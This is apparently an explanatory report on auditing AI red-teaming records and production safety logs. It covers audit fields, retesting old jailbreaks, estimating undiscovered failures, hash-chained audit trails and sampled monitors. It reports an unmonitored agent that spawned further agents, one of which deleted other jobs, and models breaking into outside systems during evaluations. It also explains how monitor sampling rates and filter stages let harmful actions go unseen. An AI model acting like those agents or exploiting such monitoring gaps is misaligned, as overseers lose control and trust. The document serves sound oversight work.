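Anthropic's release of its 2022 red-team dataset did not become the norm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by companies. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three, and the full set of attacks from only one, Anthropic's. For Claude 2, Anthropic withheld its national security findings as too sensitive and began piloting a way to share them privately. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not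 to release the model. Developers often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on a much larger body of work and presents the company's threat classification, eight lessons and case studies. These are useful for planning a test, but no one can calculate from selected cases how many findings are still open.

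Researchers also use several public sets of harmful prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's dataset with AdvBench (500 adversarial strings), BeaverTails (30,207 question-and-answer pairs) and HarmBench (about 2,400 test cases). An auditor can run such prompts on any model, but they don't record what a company found in its own product.

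Some companies show more to chosen reviewers than to the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside assessors detailed records of test runs on its open-weight gpt-oss models. The assessors suggested changes over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Such sharing is voluntary. A US executive order of October 2023 would have required developers of the riskiest models to share the results of all red-team safety tests, but it is no longer in force, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes.

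### The fields an auditor needs

Anthropic collected its data for research and training, so the data lacks much of what an audit requires. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise, including which model version and safeguards the testers will face, what instructions and resources they will have, and who is responsible for fixing the flaws they find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report developers' complaint that they need to know the model, its version, the route of access and the user's location before they can fix a reported flaw. Most reporting forms include a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The table lists the fields an auditable dataset needs and shows how far the 2022 release supplies them.

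| Field | What to record | In the 2022 dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversation | Every message, response and tool action, including those in failed attacks | Yes, apart from the removed personal information |
| System version | Model, system prompt, product, access route, settings and date | Model size and type only |
| Active safeguards | Each filter or monitor, its threshold and its decision | Type of safety intervention only |
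| Attacker's brief | Goal, instructions, time limit, tools and prior knowledge | The worker's own plan; general instructions are in the paper |
| Policy version | The rule the response broke, with its date | No |
| Label and labeller | Every verdict, and who or what gave it | Attacker's rating and an automated score; tags for 1,000 attacks |
| Severity | A grade with a written definition | No human grade |
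| Fix | The change, the person responsible and the date it went live, or the reason for accepting the risk | No |
| Retest result | Version tested, number of tries and number of successes | No |
| Use in training | Which models or classifiers trained on the item, and when | Not marked, but the paper names the group of attacks used |

The entry for safeguards has to describe how they work together. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a separate filter called WildGuard. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the organisers found an unexpectedly permissive setting after they had started processing reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed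 refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. An auditor working only from the entry "WildGuard on" would have tested a different system.

### Repeating old attacks on the deployed system

For reperformance, the auditor picks findings at random within each severity grade. The auditor repeats each attack on the archived version in which the company found the failure, to test whether the record is accurate, and on the system users reach today, to test whether the failure remains.

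Without the archived version of the model, a company can appear to have fixed failures it has not addressed. The dataset's "successes" are attacks that worked at least once, and some worked by luck. Suppose a company has 100 recorded jailbreaks that each succeed on 30% of tries. If it changes nothing and retries each one once, about 70 will fail, and it could report having fixed 70% of them. Running the same test on the old version would expose the mistake, because about 70 would fail there too.

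Trying each attack several times also helps, because 30 independent tries give the auditor about a 96% chance of catching a jailbreak that works one time in ten.

The company has to keep old model versions available so that auditors can reproduce red-team results. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of closed models usually can't see which version they have, and can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that replication may require a nearly identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and concedes that this is often difficult. Its members' assessors more commonly repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to look for errors,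 but the repeated results aren't a random sample.

A fixed script is unreliable for long conversations, so the auditor can first replay the old messages, then give a tester the original goal and a fixed amount of time to adapt the attack. The auditor should keep the two results separate, because a fix that stops the script but fails after ten minutes of adaptation has mainly made the old record obsolete.

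### Following a serious finding to its fix

The auditor starts by checking the severity grades, including regrading a sample of the minor findings, because a company can shorten its list of serious findings by calling some of them minor. For each serious finding, the auditor looks for a dated decision, the name of the person responsible, and a change to the system. A change to the model may take months to reach every product, so the auditor also needs the date it went live in each one.

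Suppose a company has 40 serious findings. It made a change for 31 of them and recorded a successful retest for 27, so it reports that it has fixed 68%. The auditor repeats the attacks and finds that only 22 of the 27 fixes hold, which lowers the figure to 55%. The company may have knowingly accepted some of the nine findings for which it made no change. This can be reasonable, for instance when the information is in school textbooks, but the dataset should contain the reason and the name of whoever approved the decision.

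A retest should include harmless requests on the same subject. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because those models gave evasive answers.

The auditor should also try to trace a sample of user complaints, incident reports and filter changes back to matching entries in the dataset. If engineers changed a filter in March to stop a particular jailbreak and the dataset has no such jailbreak, either someone found it elsewhere or the record is incomplete.

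### Checking coverage against the taxonomy

An auditor can check coverage with a simple grid whose rows are harm categories and whose columns are conditions of use, such as language, product, conversation length and access to tools. Each cell holds the number of attempts, testers, hours and distinct failures. If the company recorded only failures, the auditor cannot tell a cell that nobody tested from one where 50 experts looked for failures and found none.

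A large number of attempts can overstate how much testers searched. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks in the 2022 dataset. Some of them used templates, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them finish more paid tasks with little thought. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time tended to return to areas where harmful outputs were easy to get. A cell with 2,000 attempts from two people may therefore represent less searching than one with 200 attempts from 40 people.

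The 2022 dataset also omits whole areas, such as attacks on the models' ability to write code, although their training data included Python. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts. They interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate such datasets, and concluded that practitioners' idea of risk often leaves out the context, the kind of interaction and the particular user. The auditor can run new tests to fill the most worrying gaps. Entries tagged "Other" are also worth reading closely, since they may belong to a category the taxonomy lacks.

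### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture. They catch, tag and release some animals, then count how many in a later catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that the same method has been used to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase. An auditor can apply it to a company's internal findings and an outside team's.

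Suppose the company has recorded 120 types of failure, and an outside team that hasn't seen the list finds 80. The auditor compares the lists and finds 48 types on both. The company therefore already knew about 48 of the outside team's 80 types, or 60%. If those 80 are typical of all the types that exist, the company has found 60% of the total, which must be about 120/0.6 = 200. As a formula,

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *n*₁₂ = 120 × 80 / 48 = 200

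where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *n*₁₂ is the number of types they share. Together the lists contain 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different types, so about 48 remain unknown. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number shared.) Chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 172 to 226.

The calculation assumes that one team's success in finding a failure doesn't affect or predict the other's. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same assumption about two inspectors looking for defects. The assumption rarely holds for red teams, because they read the same papers, use similar tools and often speak the same language. Suppose both teams work only in English, and another 100 types of failure occur only in other languages. The true total is then 300, but the formula still gives 200. The estimate is also too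 low, though less severely, when some failures are easy for everyone to find, because both teams find them and this increases the overlap.

Poor records can also push the estimate up. Many bounty programmes pay only for new findings, so outsiders may not report what they think the company already knows. If the outside team in the example left out 18 of the 48 shared types, its list would shrink to 62 types, 30 of them shared, and the estimate would rise to 248. The auditor should therefore ask outside testers to submit duplicates and pay them for these too.

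The estimate also depends on what counts as one type. A stricter matching rule that found only 40 shared types would give an estimate of 240, and a looser one that found 60 would give 160. Two people should do the matching independently, using a rule they wrote before seeing the lists. The auditor should also estimate severe failures separately, though there may be too few for the estimate to be useful. A low overlap is good evidence that many types remain to be found, but a high overlap is only weak evidence that few do.

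Without an outside team, an auditor can still use the internal dataset to estimate a rough minimum for the total number of failure types. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and uses an estimator called Chao2 to calculate this lower bound. With many test sessions, it is approximately the number of types found plus *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂), where *Q*₁ is the number of types found in exactly one session and *Q*₂ the number found in exactly two. If 30 of the company's 120 types appeared in one session and 15 in two, at least 30 more probably exist. The calculation needs a record of every session in which a failure appeared, so the company shouldn't delete repeats. It can't account for failures that the testers had no chance of finding.

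### Where the evidence is weak

Developers often train a model on attacks that succeeded against it. This is a legitimate fix, but it makes the same prompts a poor test of whether the model now resists other attacks. Suppose that 60% of attempts succeed on the old version, both with the recorded prompts and with new variants. After training, 2% succeed with the recorded prompts and 40% with the variants. A retest on the recorded prompts alone would make the problem look almost solved, even though the success rate for the variants had fallen by only a third.

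A grader can also be compromised if it was used to train the models it measures. In the 2022 study, Anthropic trained its harmlessness scorer on the attacks against the largest prompted model, which made up 17,739 (46%) of all attacks. It then used the scorer both to build the rejection sampling and RLHF models and to measure them. By this score, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the RLHF models to score well by design. The improvement may be real, but an auditor would want a grader that wasn't used in training.

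Selective recording is harder to detect. Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that aren't in the released data, such as getting the RLHF model to play a malevolent character. Anthropic disclosed this in the paper, but another company might not. An auditor can use payment records as a rough check for missing attacks. In the 2022 study, 38,961 attacks make about 7,800 sets of five, and most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set, which gives a total of $58,000 to $74,000. The reported cost of at least $60,000 is consistent with that. If the cost had been twice as high, an auditor would have had reason to look for missing attacks. For staff testers, the auditor can compare the dataset with the server logs for their accounts.

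Auditing might make the records less complete. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on computer security that people share less about vulnerabilities if they regard red teaming as an audit. If recording failures hurts a company, its staff will record fewer of them. Auditors should therefore criticise missing records and unfixed failures, and not treat a long list of findings as a sign of poor safety.

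Red-team datasets also become outdated. Anthropic finished collecting this one months before ChatGPT appeared, and the largest model attacked had 52 billion parameters. Old attacks can still show whether old failures have returned, but they can't test a safeguard for an agent that sends email or runs code. An auditor should check how recent the findings in each category are, because a large total may consist mostly of attacks on products that no longer exist.

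The attackers also differ from the people who cause or suffer harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid by the set, chose their own subjects and often lacked specialist knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether some of them could judge a response about making a bomb. A criminal with a specific goal would work longer on one request and find out whether the answer worked.

The 35% success rate in the 2022 study does not measure prevalence, because ordinary users would have sent a different mix of messages. The number of findings is not a good measure either. If a company doubles its red team and records 60% more failures, the model may be as safe as before.

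### Sealed tests, variants, hashes and reading rooms

Several precautions can reduce these problems, but no single one deals with both contaminated tests and incomplete records.

| Precaution | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed held-out set | Training on the test prompts | The seal breaks if the company stores the prompts during the test |
| Variants written by the auditor | Fixes that work only on the recorded wording | Variants may be easier or harder than the originals |
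| Hashes lodged before testing | Dropping or editing items after seeing the results | Tests that the company never registered |
| Viewing on company premises | Leaks of dangerous or confidential material | The company controls the equipment; contamination remains |

A sealed set is a collection of prompts that the developers never see. An outside custodian keeps it and runs it when a new version of the model is ready. The prompts have to pass through the company's servers, which could expose them. OpenAI says it has offered some assessors zero data retention where they needed it, meaning that it does not store their prompts or the model's responses. Even then, each result the auditor reports gives the developers a hint about the prompts, so the custodian has to replace them periodically. No one should keep a dangerous new jailbreak secret from the developers to preserve a test. The developers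 can have the original at once while the custodian seals several variants.

Auditor-written variants take less work and can be used with any finding. The auditor changes the wording, language or setting but keeps the feature that made the attack work. Because some variants will be harder than the original, the auditor should also try them on the archived version. If a variant fails on both versions, it is no evidence that the fix worked.

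A hash can cover a whole test plan as well as a file of prompts. Before the test begins, the company gives an outsider a hash of the plan, including the success rule and the number of tries. Afterwards, the auditor checks that every planned prompt has a result. If the company registered five plans and reported only the one with the best results, the outsider's list will show that there were four others. A short prompt needs random text added before hashing, because otherwise someone could recover it by guessing. If the company also gives the outsider a hash of the dataset's existing records every week, it can't change last year's severity grades undetected.

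The auditor can read the dangerous records in a supervised room on company premises and take away only counts and approved notes. This is of little use if the company selects the records, so the auditor should draw the sample from the complete index. The auditor also needs to search the data and run attacks, and a secure computing environment is better for this than a reading room.

For most audits, variants seem the best place to start, since they test whether a fix works beyond the recorded prompt. Weekly hashing costs almost nothing and should begin long before an audit. A sealed set makes more sense for severe harms, where the expense of writing and replacing expert prompts is easier to justify.

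### Flaw reports from outsiders

A company's dataset should also include failures that outsiders report. In software security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Cattell and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

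The software process doesn't transfer directly to models, because everyone expects them to make some mistakes. One spam email that gets past a filter isn't worth reporting, but an easy, repeatable way to get past it is. Under the proposal, companies would write down what each model is for and add common uses they hadn't foreseen. Software would check whether a reported failure can be reproduced. An independent panel would settle disputes, since a company could otherwise dismiss a valid report by claiming the failure was within the model's normal error rate.

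The DEF CON event in 2024 put much of this into practice. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 in total. The system logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't show only the failures. Spot checks caught several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Reviewers returned most reports at the first stage, often because they gave one example of a known problem instead of demonstrating a systematic flaw. The organisers then introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic flaws, but participants submitted so many single jailbreaks that the organisers stopped paying for them after a day. McGregor and colleagues thought the most valuable missing tool was a way for participants to label the outputs themselves.

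Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even though the same flaw may affect several companies' models. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires only six fields and can send one report to several developers and databases. It may make reporting easier, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

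Some researchers stay silent because they fear the consequences. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that companies' terms of service discourage good-faith testing, and asks developers to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who do such testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports such protection and recommends disclosure centres that would pass each report to everyone who subscribes to the affected model. These proposals would also make the outside list in an auditor's capture-recapture estimate more independent of the company.

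### Who should see the data

The objections to sharing red-team data apply much more strongly to publishing it than to giving an auditor access. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons advice could do serious damage if it became public. Sharing it with an auditor bound by confidentiality adds far less risk, though every extra copy could be stolen. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers. Many other records, such as old insults from a retired model, pose little danger.

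Separating workers' identities from the records protects their privacy. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that it might publish their transcripts without names, and asked them not to reveal personal details. An auditor needs to know whether a labeller was a psychiatrist or an untrained contractor, but doesn't need the labeller's name. The company can give each worker a stable pseudonym, list their qualifications under it, and store the key that links pseudonyms to names separately.

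The law prohibits some sharing altogether. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, and this can include synthetic images. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance for such cases. FLARE-AI stops these reports and directs the user to the proper authorities. An auditor may therefore have to rely on counts, hashes and confirmation from those authorities. Companies also worry that a dated record of a known failure could help someone who sues them, but that is a better reason to fix the failure than to withhold the record from an auditor.

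Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern, since a full record may reveal an unreleased model or how a classifier works. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and its standard terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Assessors also need its written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published after this review. But under terms like these, a company could in principle stop an auditor from reporting that serious findings are unresolved. An audit contract should let the company remove dangerous or secret details, but not block or change the conclusion.

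The main argument for wider disclosure is that current reporting is too thin to be useful. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what companies should report about red teaming, and warned that it can become "security theater" when companies and regulators offer it as an answer to every risk. They accept that publishing everything could help attackers and overwhelm readers, but argue that companies should at least name the important risks they didn't test, and that publishing the cost of an exercise seems fairly harmless. Counts of attempts by category, the number of serious findings still open and the age of the oldest one could be public for the same reason. Once a fix has held for some time, the company could also release the attack so that other developers can test their models against it.

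## Production records: logs, versions and sampled conversations

A red-team dataset covers testers' conversations with a system. To learn what happened in other users' conversations, an auditor needs production records, the data a company's systems store while people use its products. These records include each safeguard's settings and decisions, as well as the conversations for as long as the company keeps them.

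Tests can't replace these records as evidence that a safeguard runs on all traffic. Each test prompt reaches the model by one route, through one product, with one account's settings. If an auditor sends 10,000 prompts through a consumer app and the classifier checks every one, that is good evidence about the app on those days. But messages from business customers, contractors and staff may reach the same model by other routes, which this test doesn't cover. Sending more prompts doesn't help, because testers can only use the routes they know about, and a gap is most likely to survive on a route nobody thought to test.

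### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own systems and disclosed it in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these workers, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with an already known type of weapon.

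The cause was a setting attached to the traffic that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers could not have noticed the problem from their usual queue, because it would be empty whether a platform had no classifier or no harmful requests.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

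This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts and less so about the 378. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have asked for weapons advice as part of the job, so an auditor would examine the red-teaming transcripts most closely. If none of the 30 that staff read was real misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been, at 95% confidence. Reading all 378 would have taken a few days and settled the question. An auditor would also want people to read a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, to estimate how many it missed.

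Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the reasoning that meaningful help with a bioweapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disagrees because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. Both agree with Anthropic that the wider lesson is worrying. The company wrote of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

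### Which record would have exposed the gap

The simplest check compares the number of messages served with the number of classifier decisions logged, every day, for each product and platform. The human feedback platforms averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a count of zero decisions would have exposed the gap on the first day if a person or an automatic alarm had checked it. The count has to come from a part of the system that the flag couldn't switch off. It also has to include decisions to let a message through, because auditors can't tell from a log of only flagged messages whether the classifier found nothing or never ran.

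Even a log of flagged messages might have been enough if anyone had asked why it was empty. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags average between three and four a day. At a similar rate, the production classifiers would have flagged about 25 messages in a normal week. Red-teaming exercises produce flags in bursts, so an occasional quiet week would be unsurprising, but someone should have questioned several months without any flags.

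A register of exemptions would also have helped. Anthropic deliberately lets some users work without these classifiers, but says it vets them manually, checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with policy and information security. By October 2024 it had planned to vet partners to compensate for any safeguard it relaxed, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2026). The 50,000 workers got much the same exemption by accident. A register listing the internal-use flag, its purpose, its owner and the number of accounts using it would have shown that a staff setting was applied to tens of thousands of outsiders.

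The register also has to start from a complete list of platforms. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since corrected that report's rating. An auditor who had checked every platform on the February list would have missed these platforms. The list is better built from the credentials that can send requests to a model, because a platform can't use the model without one.

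Unauthorized people can also obtain credentials. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to its models through a flaw in a data collection platform. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A daily check for credentials used on models their owners weren't supposed to use might have revealed the problem without the tip.

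### A minimum log

The table lists what a company would need to store for each request. Some fields stay empty for most requests, because few conversations reach a reviewer and even fewer lead to an appeal.

| Field | What to store | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Random identifier, time, product, credential and a pseudonym for the account | Whether every product appears in the log |
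| Model | Version, system prompt version and settings | Whether the model that produced the response is the one the company tested |
| Policy | Version of the content policy and of the reviewers' guidance | Which rule applied at the time |
| Safeguard configuration | Each safeguard that should have run, its version, and any flag that changes it | Whether a setting switched a safeguard off |
| Classifier result | Score and threshold, including for messages that passed, or an explicit "did not run" | Coverage, and how many messages fell just under the threshold |
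| Action taken | Allowed, steered, blocked or sent for review | Whether the action matched the rule |
| Reviewer decision | Verdict, reason, date and a pseudonym for the reviewer | Whether reviewers are consistent, and which flags they dismissed |
| Appeal | Date, outcome and reason | How often the company reversed itself |
| Account action | Warning, limit, suspension or ban, with dates | Whether repeat offenders kept their access |
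| Exemption | Scope, reason, approver, start date and expiry date | Who could use the model without a safeguard, and who allowed it |

Logs need to record the classifier version because companies retrain classifiers between model releases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote one classifier's rules after launching its Fable 5 model, then retrained the classifier to flag far fewer harmless biology requests. Without the version in the log, an auditor couldn't tell whether a fall in flags that month was the intended improvement or the result of a fault.

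The log should have a separate field for reviewers' reasons for their verdicts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people wrongly dismissed some of the company's monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings concerned training, but reviewers can make the same mistake with warnings about customers' conversations. If the log contains only the final verdict, an auditor can't tell a dismissed warning from a correct one that somebody investigated and closed.

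The text a model generates can also differ from the text the user sees. For Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of the passages the larger model writes between tool calls, to make it harder for competitors to train on them. According to ai.rud.is, a bug limited this paraphrasing on one product for a few days after launch. Auditors need the displayed text to judge harmful outputs and the original text to test the model.

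Without the conversation text, a record of this kind might take up two kilobytes. Ten million records a month would need about 20 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone holds, so cost is a poor excuse for not keeping them. Connecting the fields is harder, because the classifier's scores, the reviewer's notes and the ban may be in three systems run by three teams. A shared request identifier solves most of this problem if every system uses it from the start.

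Records like these also let an auditor check the totals that companies publish. For January to June 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. It attributes 12,614 to matches with known images, 2,018 to a classifier for new material, and 193 to other kinds of exploitation. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total. The gap may have a simple explanation, such as a category that the page doesn't list, which an auditor could find in the underlying records.

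### Audit trails and hash chains

A log of requests doesn't show who decided how the safeguards would work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording those decisions in the same trail as the technical events. Each approval or waiver becomes a dated entry with a name and a reason, instead of remaining in emails. The proposal covers a model's whole life, from choosing training data to monitoring after release, and comes with an open-source software library.

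In one of the proposal's scenarios, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's risk team must find out which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings it used, how the feature flags were configured, who approved the release, and whether anyone made an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across several engineering tools and email threads. Anthropic's gap resulted from one flag, so the most relevant part of the proposal is an entry for each flag that records its approver and intended users.

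Ojewale's group wants the trail to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it after an incident. The usual technique is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and *H* is the function that computes the new hash from them. Suppose entry 2 records an exemption for a contractor platform, and a manager later changes the approver's name in it. The second hash no longer matches the entry. The manager can recalculate it, but the third hash depends on the second and will then be wrong. To hide the change, the manager has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

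Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds. The company therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Once an auditor holds Friday's hash, altering, removing or inserting an earlier entry will produce a hash that doesn't match it. Entries made after Friday are unprotected until the company sends the next hash, so sending one every hour leaves less room for tampering than sending one every month.

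Deleting users' data would also break the chain if the conversations were part of it. To avoid this, the company can store the conversations elsewhere and put only a hash of each one in the trail, adding random text before hashing, as for short prompts. When it deletes a conversation, the hash stays and the chain can still be verified. The auditor can no longer read the text, but can confirm that a conversation existed and that the safeguards made a decision about it.

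A hash chain protects only recorded entries. If a setting stops the classifier's events from reaching the log, the chain continues with the next event from another source, and every hash is still correct. During Anthropic's gap, an intact hash chain would have shown that nobody had altered the log, but not that the classifier's events were missing. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because only events that reach the log would get numbers.

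To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a system that keeps recording when the first is turned off. Bills, network traffic or the counters on the servers that distribute requests could each provide one. US Representative Greg Casar pressed Anthropic on this point after its models broke into real organisations' systems during outside evaluations, asking in a follow-up letter whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound network traffic before 23 July. A network log shows which outside computers the model contacted, while a transcript contains what it wrote and what it received in reply.

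Sometimes a company has no log of an incident. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed the missing jobs and worked backwards from there. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

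### Monitors that check only a sample

Some safeguards are too expensive to run on everything. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models after the fact, and the share it checks depends on the type of traffic. It checks all completions with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, and 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding agents. It also checks 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and about 0.02% of everything else.

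At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent that takes 100 harmful actions has about an 18% chance that the monitor will check at least one of them, and it would have to take about 1,500 for that chance to reach 95%. Low rates can still be useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not for catching a single incident. A company that says it "monitors" its traffic could mean either the 100% tier or the 0.02% tier, so the log has to include the sampling rate and whether the monitor selected each item.

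When a monitor has several stages, the harmful actions missed at each stage also add up. Anthropic's second stage filters out false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week. thezvi notes that this stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the real problems. Suppose a monitor samples 25% of actions, its first stage catches 80% of the harmful ones in the sample, and its second stage keeps half of those. Staff then see only 10% of all harmful actions, though the company could truthfully publish the 80% figure.

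### Estimating prevalence and recall

When the log is complete, an auditor can use it to estimate how many harmful outputs users received and what share of them the classifier caught (its recall, or sensitivity). The auditor divides the conversations into groups, or strata, and samples each separately, because violations are common among flagged conversations and very rare among the rest.

For example, a product might have 10 million conversations in a month, of which the classifier flags 20,000. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged conversations and find that 60% contain real violations. They also read 5,000 of the 9.98 million unflagged conversations and find two violations.

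| Group | Conversations | Share violating in the sample | Estimated violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |
| Unflagged | 9,980,000 | 2 in 5,000, or 0.04% | 3,992 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | About 16,000 |

The estimated prevalence is therefore 0.16%, and the recall is 12,000 out of 16,000, or 75%. In general, the estimate is the sum over all strata of

*N*ₕ × *x*ₕ / *n*ₕ

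where *N*ₕ is the number of conversations in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ is the number that reviewers read, and *x*ₕ is the number of violations they found.

Two violations are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the average number in samples of this size runs from 0.24 to 7.2. The classifier could therefore have missed between about 480 and 14,400 violations, which puts its recall between 96% and 45%. A company could report that its classifier catches three quarters of harmful outputs even though the same data are consistent with its missing more than half of them.

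The flagged sample adds much less uncertainty. If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and 60% are violations, the margin of error is about four percentage points, or 900 violations, either way. Most of the reading time should therefore go to unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 50,000 of those and found 20 violations, the estimated recall would still be 75%, but the range would narrow to between 66% and 83%.

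Reviewers can find more violations for the same amount of reading if they use classifier scores to choose which conversations to read. Suppose 200,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 15 violations, which implies about 3,000 in that group. They read another 4,000 from the remaining 9.78 million and find none. The auditor then knows where many of the misses are, and the company can consider lowering the threshold. But the larger group could still contain about 7,300 violations, since zero in 4,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.075%. To show that it contains fewer than 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 of its conversations without finding a violation.

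A second person should check every violation that reviewers find in the unflagged sample, because real violations are so rare there that false alarms can easily outnumber them. This check takes little time because there are few cases. The auditor can also mix in conversations that specialists have already labelled to estimate how many violations the reviewers missed.

The auditor should also draw the sample, and only after the company has lodged the hash of that month's log. Otherwise someone could remove the worst conversations first. The sampling list must include conversations the company no longer holds. If a fifth of the traffic comes from customers whose data the company doesn't keep, the estimate covers only the other four fifths, and the auditor has no particular reason to think the two groups of conversations are alike.

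### Checking that the tested model is the served model

A company's test results and its production records may concern different systems. The most direct check is to compare a hash of the model weights the testers used with a hash of the weights on the production servers. This requires access to the servers, or at least to a security chip that measures the software as it loads and signs the result.

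Deployed models with the same weights can have different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 with broader blocking classifiers and restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations. Their weights would produce the same hash, even though Mythos 5 will answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the system prompts, the active flags, and the classifiers and their thresholds.

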